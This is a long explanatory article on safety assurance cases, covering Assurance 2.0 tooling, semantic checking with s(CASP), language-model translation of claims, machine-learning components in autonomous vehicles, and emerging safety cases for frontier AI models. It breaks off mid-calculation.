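An assurance case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to 400 documents, according to research cited in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024). *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes certification under existing standards as the part of developing safety-critical software that takes the most time and money.

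DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tried to reduce this cost with a programme called Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS), meant to help certifiers decide quickly whether a system's risk is acceptable. Some ARCOS teams generated evidence and others organised it. In a project called Clarissa, Honeywell, Adelard, SRI International and the University of Texas at Dallas worked on building assurance cases and extended Adelard's software to support Assurance 2.0.

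In *CLARISSA*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues (2023) blame part of the problem on developers having to follow detailed rules without knowing the reasons for them, and on regulators knowing much less than developers about the design. These gaps in knowledge make it hard to introduce new methods that could save time and money.

### DO-178C as an implicit case

DO-178C resembles an assurance case without the argument. Its 71 objectives are claims, and developers supply evidence for them. The implied top claim is that the software is safe enough to fly.

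Writing an argument in Assurance 2.0 shows where it has gaps. Varadarajan and colleagues give an example of concretion in which the claim that software "is correct" becomes the claim that it "satisfies DO-178C". This step needs a side-claim that software satisfying DO-178C is correct, but DO-178C gives no argument for that. The good safety record of certified aircraft supports DO-178C's objectives as a set, but it doesn't show what each one contributes.

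An alternative called Overarching Properties starts from three broad claims: that the developers have captured what the system is meant to do (intent), that the system does it (correctness), and that anything else it does is harmless (acceptability, also called innocuity). According to Varadarajan and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration is increasingly recognising this approach, especially for software that uses machine learning. Developers still have to argue for the claims, and can reuse evidence produced for DO-178C.

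### What was built on the ASCE editor

ASCE, Adelard's commercial editor for assurance cases, supports CAE and GSN. Adelard's *ASCE* datasheet (2022) describes version 5.1, which added the five blocks and defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby called Clarissa a prototype in 2024, but their project page now lists it as available from Adelard.

The most basic function is validity checking. ASCE flags claims without arguments, missing evidence or side-claims, broken links and unresolved defeaters. A structural check like this can confirm that a step has a side-claim, but a person still has to judge whether the step is convincing. It therefore can't ensure that subclaims deductively entail their parent claims, although Varadarajan and colleagues write that it does.

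Clarissa also calculates confidence by the sum of doubts, and colours claims green, amber or red for high, medium or low confidence. *Enabling Theory-based Continuous Assurance* (Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one claim is amber even though all the claims below it are green, because their small doubts add up. That claim and another amber one then help turn the claim above them red. The colours direct attention to weak areas, but the sum of doubts is pessimistic, so a large case could have a red top claim even if every claim at the bottom is green.

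Besides marking and hiding defeaters, ASCE lets authors list them in a table they can filter and export. In Clarissa, a theory can also include known objections, and anyone who applies the theory must refute each one or justify accepting the remaining risk. For example, a theory of timing trials could include the objection that engineers restarted the controller before every trial, so reviewers of the parcel robot wouldn't have to think of it themselves.

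Clarissa's synthesis assistant, a research tool, builds parts of a case from a library of theories. Users give it a formal top claim, a description of the system, the theories, possible defeaters and the available evidence. It uses the theories to divide the claim into subclaims, and produces a diagram and a written summary. *Assuring Transformative Technologies* (Bloomfield, 2024) gives an example about a reactor's shutdown system. One theory divides the claim that the system meets its requirements into a claim about functional requirements and a claim about non-functional ones. Another theory divides each of these into two, giving four claims in total: for each type of requirement, that engineers captured the requirements correctly and that they implemented them.

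The assistant can also generate every case that satisfies a constraint, so that authors can choose the cheapest or simplest, and it can identify unused evidence. Bloomfield expects reviewers to spend more time checking whether the theories are valid and relevant. This would be an improvement if the theories are good, but Bloomfield lists the benefits for complexity as something to test by experiment.

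The developers also connected Clarissa to a system that tracks changes in software. They simulated an update that made a program depend on log4j, a code library with a known security vulnerability. The tracking system detected the changed files and reran the relevant analyses, which showed that a security property no longer held. The synthesis assistant then generated a defeater and attached it to the affected claim. A code change can therefore automatically reopen a claim, at least when an analysis tool already checks for the problem it introduces.

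Clarissa's developers, Varadarajan and colleagues, believe that it supports defeaters better than two other tools, AACE and AdvoCATE. They base this on a comparison of features, not a test with users.

### Checking the meaning of claims

A structural check cannot detect that "the software has no vulnerabilities" conflicts with "the software has residual security risks". For this, Clarissa translates the case into logic. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, demonstrate the method on ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for drones:

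1. A person or a language model divides each claim into an object, a property and an environment. For "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", the object is the software and the property is being fit for purpose.
2. ASCE converts the case into a logic program. Evidence becomes facts, argument steps become rules, and the top claim becomes a query for the program to prove.
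3. Experts add rules about what a good case should contain or must not contain.
4. A reasoning program called s(CASP) works backward from the query to the facts that would support it. If it can't prove the query, the user runs the opposite query to get an explanation of what went wrong.

The program uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to incomplete information. It can assume a statement doesn't hold when it can't find a proof, and withdraw a conclusion when given new information. The table shows the main checks.

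| Check | What s(CASP) looks for | Example from ArduCopter |
|---|---|---|
| Indefeasibility | A proof of the top claim with no unresolved defeaters | The query failed, and the opposite query returned unresolved defeaters. |
| Consistency | Properties that the same object cannot have together | Experts wrote rules listing the conflicting properties. |
| Adequacy | All the properties needed to support a claim | A claim about requirements testing needs tests that cover the requirements, pass, and achieve structural coverage. |
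| Completeness | A required property for every object of a given type | The security assessment lacked the property "process complete". |
| Correct use of theories | Terms of the type that each theory expects | Authors choose the terms from a list defined in advance. |
| Compatible theories | Theories that should not appear together | Requirements testing at DO-178C's level C conflicts with code coverage at level A. |

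The result for the security assessment could mean that the assessment is unfinished, or that it is finished but the case doesn't record this. The check can't distinguish the two, but a reviewer can use it to see where to look. Murugesan and colleagues present these results to illustrate the method. They don't report how many problems it found in the whole case, how many were genuine or whether reviewers had missed them.

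The checks also depend on people writing the right rules. *Semantic Analysis of Assurance Cases using s(CASP)* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2023) points out that "good driver" and "bad driver" are opposites in English but not necessarily in logic, so somebody has to tell the program that they conflict. The 2024 paper gives another example, based on Holloway's case about Tim's driving, which doesn't mention the condition of Tim's car. An adequacy rule could detect this omission, but only if the rule's author had already thought of the car. Once somebody has written the rule, though, Clarissa can apply it to every later version of the case.

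### How often translation fails

Murugesan and colleagues describe the language model's help with translation as "limited" and give no error rate. In May 2024, Bloomfield reported an accuracy of about 96% on a collection of anonymised claims from real cases. The failures included claims too general to translate without more context.

A later test gave a less favourable result. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, used Google's Gemini Pro to translate 285 real claims into a simple subject–verb–object form and back into English. The final version matched the original directly for 101 claims and preserved the meaning of another 148. The translation changed or lost the meaning of the other 36, about 13%. In one claim, for example, it reduced "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities".

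The two tests may have used different standards, so translation did not necessarily become worse. Either error rate is a problem for an entire case. If errors are independent, the chance of translating 20 claims without an error is about 44% at the 2024 rate and 7% at the 2025 rate. A mistranslation could make s(CASP) report a false problem or approve an argument for a claim that isn't in the case.

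Translating back into English helps people find errors, but it can also hide them. One of the phrases, "Threat assessment by system architecture", has no verb. Bloomfield warns that if the model wrongly translated it as a claim that the assessment is adequate, the translation back into English would repeat that claim. A reviewer would have to compare it carefully with the original to notice that the original only mentions an assessment. Bloomfield recommends filtering out incomplete sentences first, using a richer logical form and keeping people involved.

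### The ArduCopter case

The ArduCopter case argues that the drone's software is fit for autonomous surveillance flights within a fixed boundary. Its three main branches follow the Overarching Properties:

- **Intent:** The developers captured the safety and security requirements, using aviation standards for safety and a structured security analysis.
- **Correctness:** Tests, formal verification and reviews show that the software implements its requirements.
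- **Acceptability:** Analyses show that the implementation contains no known hazards or vulnerabilities.

The case uses four theories. One concerns static analysis, and the claim in its template is that a given tool guarantees a given property of a given piece of code. Applying it meant filling in the name of a particular analyser, the ArduCopter code and the property, then attaching the evidence the theory requires.

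Most of the defeaters concerned weak justifications or claims that lacked evidence. Murugesan and colleagues call the case realistic in size and complexity but don't say how many claims it contains, so its size can't easily be compared with the 509 entries in the CERN case. Honeywell and SRI also belonged to the DesCert team, which produced evidence for ArduCopter under ARCOS. The case was therefore a good test of whether the tools work together, but not of whether outsiders could use them.

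DesCert focused on Advanced Fail Safe, a safety monitor that detects certain failures and helps the drone recover. Its requirements cover low battery, loss of GPS, communication problems and boundary breaches. The team wrote these requirements in CLEAR and generated tests from them. They also used a model checker, a program that systematically searches for violations of a stated property.

The monitor does a similar job to the one in F3269, a standard for keeping drones with complex functions within safe limits. In the current edition, ASTM International's *ASTM F3269-21* (2021), a safety monitor checks for misbehaviour and the system controls how it uses the complex function's output. Developers could check the ArduCopter case against this edition or the earlier F3269-17 to look for possible defeaters.

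Murugesan and colleagues report evaluating the tools on industrial avionics and nuclear case studies and receiving positive feedback from authors and evaluators. Only the developers have reported these results, and positive feedback doesn't show that the tools find more faults or save time.

### A nuclear pilot

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started the HARDENS research project to explore new ways of engineering a reactor's protection system, which shuts down the reactor if conditions become unsafe. According to the abstract of *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, the NRC's longer-term question was whether such a system could be safe enough without diverse redundancy, meaning a backup built in a different way.

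HARDENS used a "correct by construction" approach, in which engineers develop software from precise models and formally verify it as they go. Bloomfield then built an Assurance 2.0 case for it, working partly backward to reconstruct the reasons for the design. Ten generic theories were enough to explain the core of the case, with some additions for handwritten code and for the hardware and software implementation.

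The defeaters included doubts about whether some steps between models were formal proofs or only transcriptions from one notation to another, and whether the engineers had specified the handwritten code for the display and self-tests. Other classes of defeater concerned the tracing of requirements through the design and the independence of parts of the system. Bloomfield acknowledged that some doubts might come from misunderstanding HARDENS, and others from the project's limited scope.

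Much of the evidence consisted of instructions for generating results rather than the results. Bloomfield assumed that anyone following them could produce the evidence. That is acceptable for demonstrating a method, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a reactor would need to see the results.

The pilot also left out the translation to logic, the confirmation measures, the confidence calculations and the theories that connect a probability of no faults to risk. It therefore tested only how well blocks, theories and defeaters can explain a complicated design. Bloomfield said the aim was not to judge whether HARDENS would be acceptable in a real reactor. A follow-on project with the NRC is developing ways to use assurance cases in licensing reviews of the most critical digital safety systems.

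### Cases drafted by language models

Clarissa's synthesis assistant builds arguments from theories that people have written. A language model can write the claims and arguments itself, which is more flexible but gives reviewers more to check.

Odu and colleagues gave templates for GSN cases, expressed as logical rules, to GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o and asked the models to fill in the details of particular systems. The models could produce cases that complied with the templates, but they sometimes misunderstood the relationships between elements and did worse than human experts. The researchers recommended that people and models work together. Their results are from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

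A more recent system writes the case from a company's documents. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, tried it on a wildfire monitor that has to comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. The system starts with a legal requirement and a short product description. It searches the documents repeatedly, refining its search based on what it finds, and then writes a case in CAE form. The researchers used a fairly small model that they could run locally to keep the documents confidential.

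The system generated 70 cases covering seven requirements. Of their 356 items of evidence, 307 (86%) cited a company document. The researchers treat the other 49 as possible gaps in the company's documentation, although the system may have failed to find the right file. They also say that the 86% figure measures whether evidence can be traced, not whether it is correct. A case could cite a real document for every claim but misinterpret those documents.

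The researchers trained another model to judge whether the text of one item supports the text of another. It was right 88% of the time on records from an independent auditor, but the test contained at most 30 pairs. The product's owner also rated how well highlighted words explained the model's judgements, and the ratings averaged 3.06 out of 5. Neither test measured whether the 70 cases were good enough to show compliance with the law.

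In the 2025 talk, Bloomfield asked whether AI would do better than the people who struggle to write good cases. The answer depends partly on why they struggle. Some of the difficulty is in managing large documents, and automating that would save effort. But people also struggle because they are working out why the system is safe, and automating that could leave them with a convincing document about a system they don't understand.

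Bloomfield concluded that language models were useful assistants for translating claims but not yet a complete solution. Bloomfield also described asking ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to the HARDENS work. They found the general class of the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, but not the defeater itself. Models available in late 2026 are much stronger, so they might do better on both tasks. Bloomfield called for shared benchmarks to evaluate such tools, and expected the burden of justification to shift, so that engineers who now have to justify using AI to write an assurance case may eventually have to justify not using it.

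## Use on autonomous vehicles and machine learning

People designed the software that makes up the ArduCopter autopilot and the HARDENS reactor protection system, and an engineer can explain why each part should work. Most autonomous vehicles also use machine learning, in which a program adjusts a model's numerical settings until its outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule such a model uses to recognise a pedestrian, so an assurance case cannot cite it.

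### What a learned component takes away

Suppose the parcel robot's owner wants it to travel at 3 metres per second, twice its current speed. It would then need 3.6 metres to stop, and a person walking towards it would cover another 3.3 metres in the same time, so it would have to react to people about 7 metres away. A laser scanner can detect objects at that distance, but most of them would be bushes and benches, and a robot that stopped for them all would stop too often to make its deliveries. The developers therefore add a camera and a neural network, which they train on labelled photographs to pick out people.

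Machine learning complicates concretion, the step from a vague claim to a precise one. A vehicle must recognise people who crouch, push prams or carry boxes that hide their faces, and no specification lists every way a person can look. The training photographs take the place of detailed requirements. If they include nobody in a wheelchair, a requirement is missing, but reviewers have no written list in which to notice the gap.

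Substitution steps also fail for the network. For the stop software, the developers could argue from requirements to specification to source code, justifying each step. With the network, they can trace a requirement to a group of photographs or to the network as a whole, but not to the part that implements it, so they have to argue directly from the requirement to test results.

The substitution from a measured claim to a useful one is also weaker, because success on one set of images may not carry over to another. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) describes a traffic-light detector trained on images from Germany, the United States and Brazil. Its average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed and false detections, was 0.85 on a German test set, 0.51 on an American one and 0.55 on a Brazilian one.

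Decomposition needs a complete list of hazards or conditions, which is hard to compile for an open environment such as a public road. Other road users can act unexpectedly, and may change their behaviour once they know that a vehicle has no driver. Developers limit the problem by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work. The side-claim must then show that this definition covers every condition that matters to the network, which may be sensitive to things that people would ignore.

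If five sensors each detect 90% of objects and fail independently, a majority of them will detect 99.1%. This calculation can fail for learned components because they often have difficulty with the same inputs. In one comparison that Bloomfield and colleagues cite, the best system for tracking people in video missed about 24% of their individual appearances. If it had missed people at random from one frame to the next, it would have found almost everyone within a second or two. Instead, it lost track of 22% of them for most of the time they were in view, so further images of a person it had missed once apparently added little.

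Evidence incorporation is the least affected block, since testers can still record what the network did.

### The 2021 templates

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote the templates for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. They had in mind an unarmed transport vehicle that drives on roads and grass, and a surveillance drone. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. It is supported by the claims that the requirements cover everything needed for safety, that the system meets them when it enters service, and that it will continue to meet them. Five templates develop parts of this argument.

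| Template | What the developers have to show | A difficulty with learned components |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. | Testers cannot easily derive test cases from a requirement such as "detect objects". |
| Hazard analysis | Competent people used suitable methods and found the relevant hazards, causes and controls. | It is hard to estimate how often the component will fail. |
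| Safety monitor | Guards detect trouble in time, and a recovery action makes the vehicle safe. | A guard that reacts too readily can itself create danger. |
| Learned sensor | The development process and the trials together justify enough confidence. | Benchmark scores do not translate directly into failures per demand. |
| Adaptation | Changes are appropriate and correctly made, and the organisation can manage further ones. | The full effect of retraining is hard to determine. |

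The monitor template has three kinds of guard. An environment guard checks whether conditions resemble those in the training data. A health guard checks for signs that the model is under stress, for instance by making small changes to the most influential parts of an image and counting how often the answer stays the same. A behaviour guard checks that inputs and outputs stay within set limits. No single guard is enough. For example, a network could pass the health guard by confidently giving the same wrong answer to every version of an unfamiliar image, so the environment guard has to detect that the image is unfamiliar.

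In this template, only the sensor uses machine learning. The guards and recovery actions are conventional software, because the case relies on them more than on the sensor.

The templates also include a pattern for incorporating doubts. The case's author states a claim and a level of confidence in it, lists the sources of doubt beside it, and adds a calculation step that yields the same claim with a revised level of confidence. For example, one doubt about the claim that the requirements are well-defined is that nobody can trace them through the network. The developers might respond with extra tests for each requirement, and the doubt would become an ordinary claim that testing makes up for the lack of traceability.

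This turns an objection into part of the supporting argument, but it adds less confidence than it appears to in the diagram. In the qualitative version, once people judge that no significant doubts remain, the revised confidence is effectively the same as the original, so answering the objections justifies the confidence the author already claimed. Any increase has to come from new evidence, and extra tests show only that the network handles more examples, not that it handles every case. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that such replies may reduce a doubt without removing it, and that developers may have to weaken the claim instead. Under the later rules for defeaters, developers who did not weaken the claim would have to accept whatever was left as a residual doubt.

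### When the system changes

An autonomous vehicle will need new software as its developers collect data and discover faults. The adaptation template divides the claim about future safety into three claims: that the agreed changes are the right ones, that engineers implement and deploy them correctly, and that the organisation has an adequate system for managing change. That system has to work on several timescales, because a failed part or a cyberattack needs an immediate response and new legislation may take years.

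After retraining a network, developers would repeat earlier tests to check that its performance has not dropped. They might release it to a few vehicles first, but this puts several versions on the road at once, and developers have to show in the assurance case that these versions interact safely. Keeping the old version can also be unsafe, because it may have a known critical flaw.

In the worked example, the developers resolve a doubt about changes to conventional components but not one about re-verifying the learned components. This is realistic because engineers who change one function in ordinary software can often show that others are unaffected, whereas retraining a network may alter how it responds to almost any image.

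Bloomfield and colleagues discussed the requirements and the monitor design at two workshops in 2020 and reported favourable feedback. When they published the templates, they had not yet applied them to a specific vehicle but planned to do so next. The report contains no evidence that anyone can complete a convincing case with the templates, so they are most useful as an organised list of problems.

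### Trials with a golf cart

The templates drew on an earlier project called TIGARS, a partnership between Adelard, three Japanese organisations and City, University of London. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes its results. The project's test vehicle was a golf cart with a stereo camera, a laser scanner and YOLO, a widely used neural network for recognising objects.

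In the tests that Bloomfield and colleagues report, the cart ran on rollers in a small laboratory, facing panels with pictures of people or cars, and its software also ran in a fully virtual simulator. The team wanted to compare the two methods and find out where each differed from reality.

In the laboratory, YOLO often identified a panel with a picture of a car as a "bed", probably because of the white space around the car. It also labelled some nearby equipment a "fridge". The cart sometimes classified a stationary object at a safe distance as too close, and a single mistaken brake signal would bring it to a complete stop. The laser scanner was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but it could miss an obstacle there or measure its distance incorrectly.

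The poor recognition of cars, the forced stops and the blind-spot failures never appeared in the simulator. The simulator also took about a minute to process 57 seconds of data, so it fell steadily further behind. Its timing varied from run to run, so engineers comparing two versions of the software could not be sure that the software had caused any difference in the results.

Many of these faults had nothing to do with machine learning. They show that a test log is only as informative as the equipment that produced it, so an assurance case would need side-claims about the simulator as well as the vehicle. The trials were too early and too small to show whether the cart was safe, and they did not test the templates, which came later.

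### The mileage problem

If nobody can explain why a network works, developers might hope to rely on its record instead. The difficulty is that fatal crashes are rare. The figures in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) imply that there were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove in 2013. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that its vehicles are no worse. With no deaths in testing, it needs enough miles that vehicles with the human death rate would have had at most a 5% chance of avoiding one:

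(1 − 0.0000000109)^n = 0.05

The solution is about 275 million miles. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance.

Showing that a vehicle is safer than human drivers takes much longer if the improvement is modest. The research organisation RAND calculated that a test of vehicles with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would need 4.97 billion miles. About 43 people would die over that distance, compared with 54 if the vehicles were only as safe as human drivers. With fewer miles, the difference could easily be due to chance.

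In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) reduce the burden of road testing by using what engineers know before it begins. They use a variant of conservative Bayesian inference in which the prior belief is about how low the death rate is, rather than whether the system is free of faults.

For example, suppose the engineers begin 90% confident that the death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. In the worst case, the other 10% of their belief is on a rate just above the human one. The odds that the vehicle is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. The test miles therefore have to improve the odds by a factor of only 19/9, or about 2.1:

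n ≈ ln(19/9) / (0.0000000109 − 0.000000000109) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of the 275 million miles needed without the prior belief, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* compares the same two figures. But if the engineers begin only 50% confident, the formula gives about 273 million miles, which is almost no saving. Nearly all the benefit comes from the strong initial belief, which the engineers have to justify from the vehicle's design and development, and this is difficult to do when the vehicle has a learned component.

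The method can also require more testing than the others in the comparison, with 10 to 20 times as many miles needed if 43 people die. In the worst case, the engineers' initial confidence applies only to vehicles that would hardly ever kill anyone. The deaths rule out such vehicles, so the initial confidence no longer helps.

Fleets are now large enough to drive distances of this order. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. But a company changes its software many times over such a distance, and strictly the miles are evidence only about the version that drove them. Zhao and colleagues therefore also looked for a trend in how often human drivers took over during 51 months of Waymo's public road tests. A steady improvement is encouraging, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out in the templates that reliability does not always improve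 from one version to the next. Each new version still needs some testing of its own, and they doubt that results from earlier versions of a learned component can support a claim about a new one.

### Guarding the component

In their report *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should trust the learned component as little as possible. They call this the dependability perspective, in contrast to the "trustworthy" perspective, which tries to assure the learned component itself. In their view, nobody can understand a learned component as completely as traditional assurance requires. They propose surrounding it with simpler systems that check it and can intervene.

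In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a choice between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI". They want policymakers to require or encourage external monitoring, diverse components and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk systems. Their best argument is that engineers can understand a simple guard completely. If the guard reliably prevents every dangerous action, the assurance case no longer depends on knowing why the network made a mistake.

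The parcel robot shows the benefit and the drawback of a simple guard. Its developers could keep the old rule that the robot brakes for anything the laser scanner detects within 3 metres. The rule doesn't depend on recognising people, so no mistake by the network can disable it. But at 3 metres per second the robot needs 3.6 metres to stop, so it would hit even a person standing still. The guard fully protects people only at the old speed, at which the robot didn't need the network. Extending the rule to 7 metres would make the robot stop for every bush within that distance.

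A car has the same problem on a larger scale. It cannot brake sharply for everything ahead, so its guard has to distinguish a child from a plastic bag, which usually takes machine learning. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) analyse this difficulty through the vehicle's model of the world, its internal picture of its surroundings. If the model is accurate, conventional software can calculate whether a manoeuvre is safe. But a learned perception system builds the model, and they hold that nobody can assure the model's accuracy.

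They recommend diversity where guards need machine learning. Suppose a car's main system and its guard each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. If the guard instead misses 5% of the people whom the main system misses, perhaps those in dark clothing at night, both miss the same person once in 20,000 encounters. The assurance case then depends on a claim about how often the two systems fail together, which is hard to establish for two networks that may have learned from similar images.

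Another check suggested in the 2021 templates is for the vehicle to predict each sensor's next reading. If one reading differs from its prediction, that sensor is probably wrong, but if most of them differ, the surroundings have probably changed. This can expose a sudden error, but not an object that every sensor has consistently missed.

### Assuring the component

The best-known guidance for assuring the machine-learning component itself comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process and a set of safety-case patterns in GSN. The process has six stages, which cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Developers do the assurance work as they build the component, and produce 34 documents or other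 items of evidence.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the whole AMLAS process to a learned component that detects pedestrians for an emergency-braking system. SMIRK is a demonstrator that runs in a simulator under a deliberately narrow range of conditions. The work shows that a team can complete an AMLAS case, but not that the component would be safe on a real road.

The best argument for AMLAS is that perception is unavoidable. If the guard needs a learned component too, somebody has to decide how far to trust it, and the obvious basis is information about its data, training and tests. Developers who treated the component purely as a black box would ignore this information and could miss a serious gap, such as the absence of wheelchair users from the robot's photographs. AMLAS also derives the component's requirements from the system around it, rather than from a general notion of trustworthiness,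 which matters because hazards differ between systems.

AMLAS is limited in what its evidence can establish. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness, and its guidance covers only models trained offline on labelled examples. In the TIGARS notes, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that pointwise robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the answer, does not support a claim that the whole vehicle is robust. A network could be stable around every test image and still fail to recognise a person in a costume. They suspect that some vision systems are inherently impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety.

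The two positions overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives are needed where a guard depends on machine learning, and describe a continuum between them. The 2021 templates include a case for the learned sensor as well as one for the monitor around it. For a slow vehicle that can safely stop whenever it is unsure, a simple guard is the better basis for a case because people can check it. At motorway speeds, the case has to rely partly on learned perception. Guards can lower the reliability required of each network, but the developers still need AMLAS-style evidence about each network and evidence that the networks don't fail together.

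### What developers and regulators use

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a safety case and lists many issues for developers to consider, but lets them choose the notation. Bloomfield and colleagues group it with PAS 1881, a British specification, as part of a trend towards setting goals and expecting a structured case. A developer could therefore follow UL 4600 using GSN, Assurance 2.0 or neither.

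Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 provides for official safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In Assurance 2.0, this goal still needs a concretion step, in which somebody decides whether "as safe" refers to deaths, all injuries or behaviour in particular situations. A vehicle might do better than a careful driver on one of these measures and worse on another.

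Companies have published outlines of their safety cases. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, released the framework of its case in 2021 and announced that it had completed the case when it began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025. In a 2023 paper, Waymo described how it builds and judges its safety case. These publications explain the main claims and the kinds of evidence behind them, but they don't include enough of the detailed argument for readers to tell whether the steps are deductive or how reviewers dealt with objections.

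AMLAS and the SMIRK case use GSN. The 2021 templates use the blocks and defeaters of Assurance 2.0 but are not a case for any particular vehicle. The list of applications on Bloomfield and Rushby's project page has one entry, a review of a safety case for Google DeepMind's language models. A company may be using Assurance 2.0 privately, but there is no sign of it in these published cases.

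## Use on frontier AI

Safety cases for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have tended to concentrate on one kind of harm, such as help with cyberattacks. This is because the same model may write software, answer medical questions and help run a company's internal systems, so its developers cannot define a single task and set of operating conditions as they could for a driverless car.

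### How safety cases reached AI developers

In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed that AI companies use safety cases to justify deployment decisions, and pointed to six British industries that already used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It counted training and adding safeguards as development, so a developer might need a case long before release. The UK's AI Security Institute also took up the subject that year. Its researchers wrote templates for particular arguments, and *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues) argued that such cases could help show decision-makers that a system is safe, while listing open questions about method. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Anthropic and Google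 DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

OpenAI announced its own plans in September 2026. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model earns rewards for successful behaviour. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and expected difficulty in making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody designed. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. They apply only to reinforcement learning, and not to deployment inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

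By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as one of the new processes it had already introduced (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

OpenAI defines safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". That definition would fit Assurance 2.0, GSN or plain prose, and OpenAI doesn't tie it to any of them. In September the company was still writing a framework to codify its practice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, cites ISO 42001 as an influence, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI, not how to structure an argument.

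Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the September guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Mowshowitz thought they were a good list to aim for and far ahead of current practice, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. The guidelines mostly list actions, such as reviewing training data, recording dissent and getting senior staff's approval. An Assurance 2.0 case would also need a top claim about the training run and an argument that these actions are enough to make it true.

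### A case about cyber misuse

Developers can argue that a model is safe in several ways. In an inability argument, they conclude that the model cannot cause a given harm. In a control argument, they accept that the model could cause the harm and rely on safeguards to prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, they rely on the model itself not to cause the harm, even though it could.

In February 2025, Steve Barrett and five colleagues at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce applied Assurance 2.0 to an inability argument. They took the argument from an existing template, and reported the work in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The top of the argument has this shape:

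- Top claim: deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Subclaim: even without safeguards, the system would not give attackers extra help with conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting.
  - Subclaim: the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

The subclaims are much stronger than the top claim needs. The top claim, "no unacceptable risk", allows some risk, but a single counter-example would refute a subclaim such as "no risk of novel cyberattacks". According to Barrett and colleagues, a developer can either make a very strong claim and accept lower confidence in it, or make a weaker one, for instance that the probability of harm above a stated number of lives or dollars is at most a stated percentage. People can be more confident in the weaker claim, but somebody has to choose the figures. For cars and aircraft, the standards ISO 26262 and DO-178C specify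 how much assurance work each level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI, so each developer has to decide how much is enough.

#### A panel of language models

To calculate confidence in the top claim, the team needed a probability for each claim at the bottom of the argument. Expert estimates are hard for outsiders to trust, because outsiders can't always see the reasoning and a different expert might give a different number. The team therefore used a variation on the Delphi method, with language models in place of all the experts. In an ordinary Delphi study, several experts make estimates separately, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

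Barrett and colleagues argue that this makes the estimates reproducible and could make them more transparent, since others can run the same panel and read what each model wrote. But a panel can give the same wrong answer every time. Models trained on similar text are likely to share mistakes, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than agreement among five people with different backgrounds. Nobody can reproduce an estimate after a company withdraws the model that made it. Barrett and colleagues recommend the method only for further investigation.

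#### Why useful numbers were hard to obtain

The team then combined probabilities for a small fragment of the case, with seven components, using the product and the sum of doubts. By either rule, 95% confidence in the fragment's overall claim required about 99.3% confidence in every component:

product: 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × 0.007 ≈ 0.95

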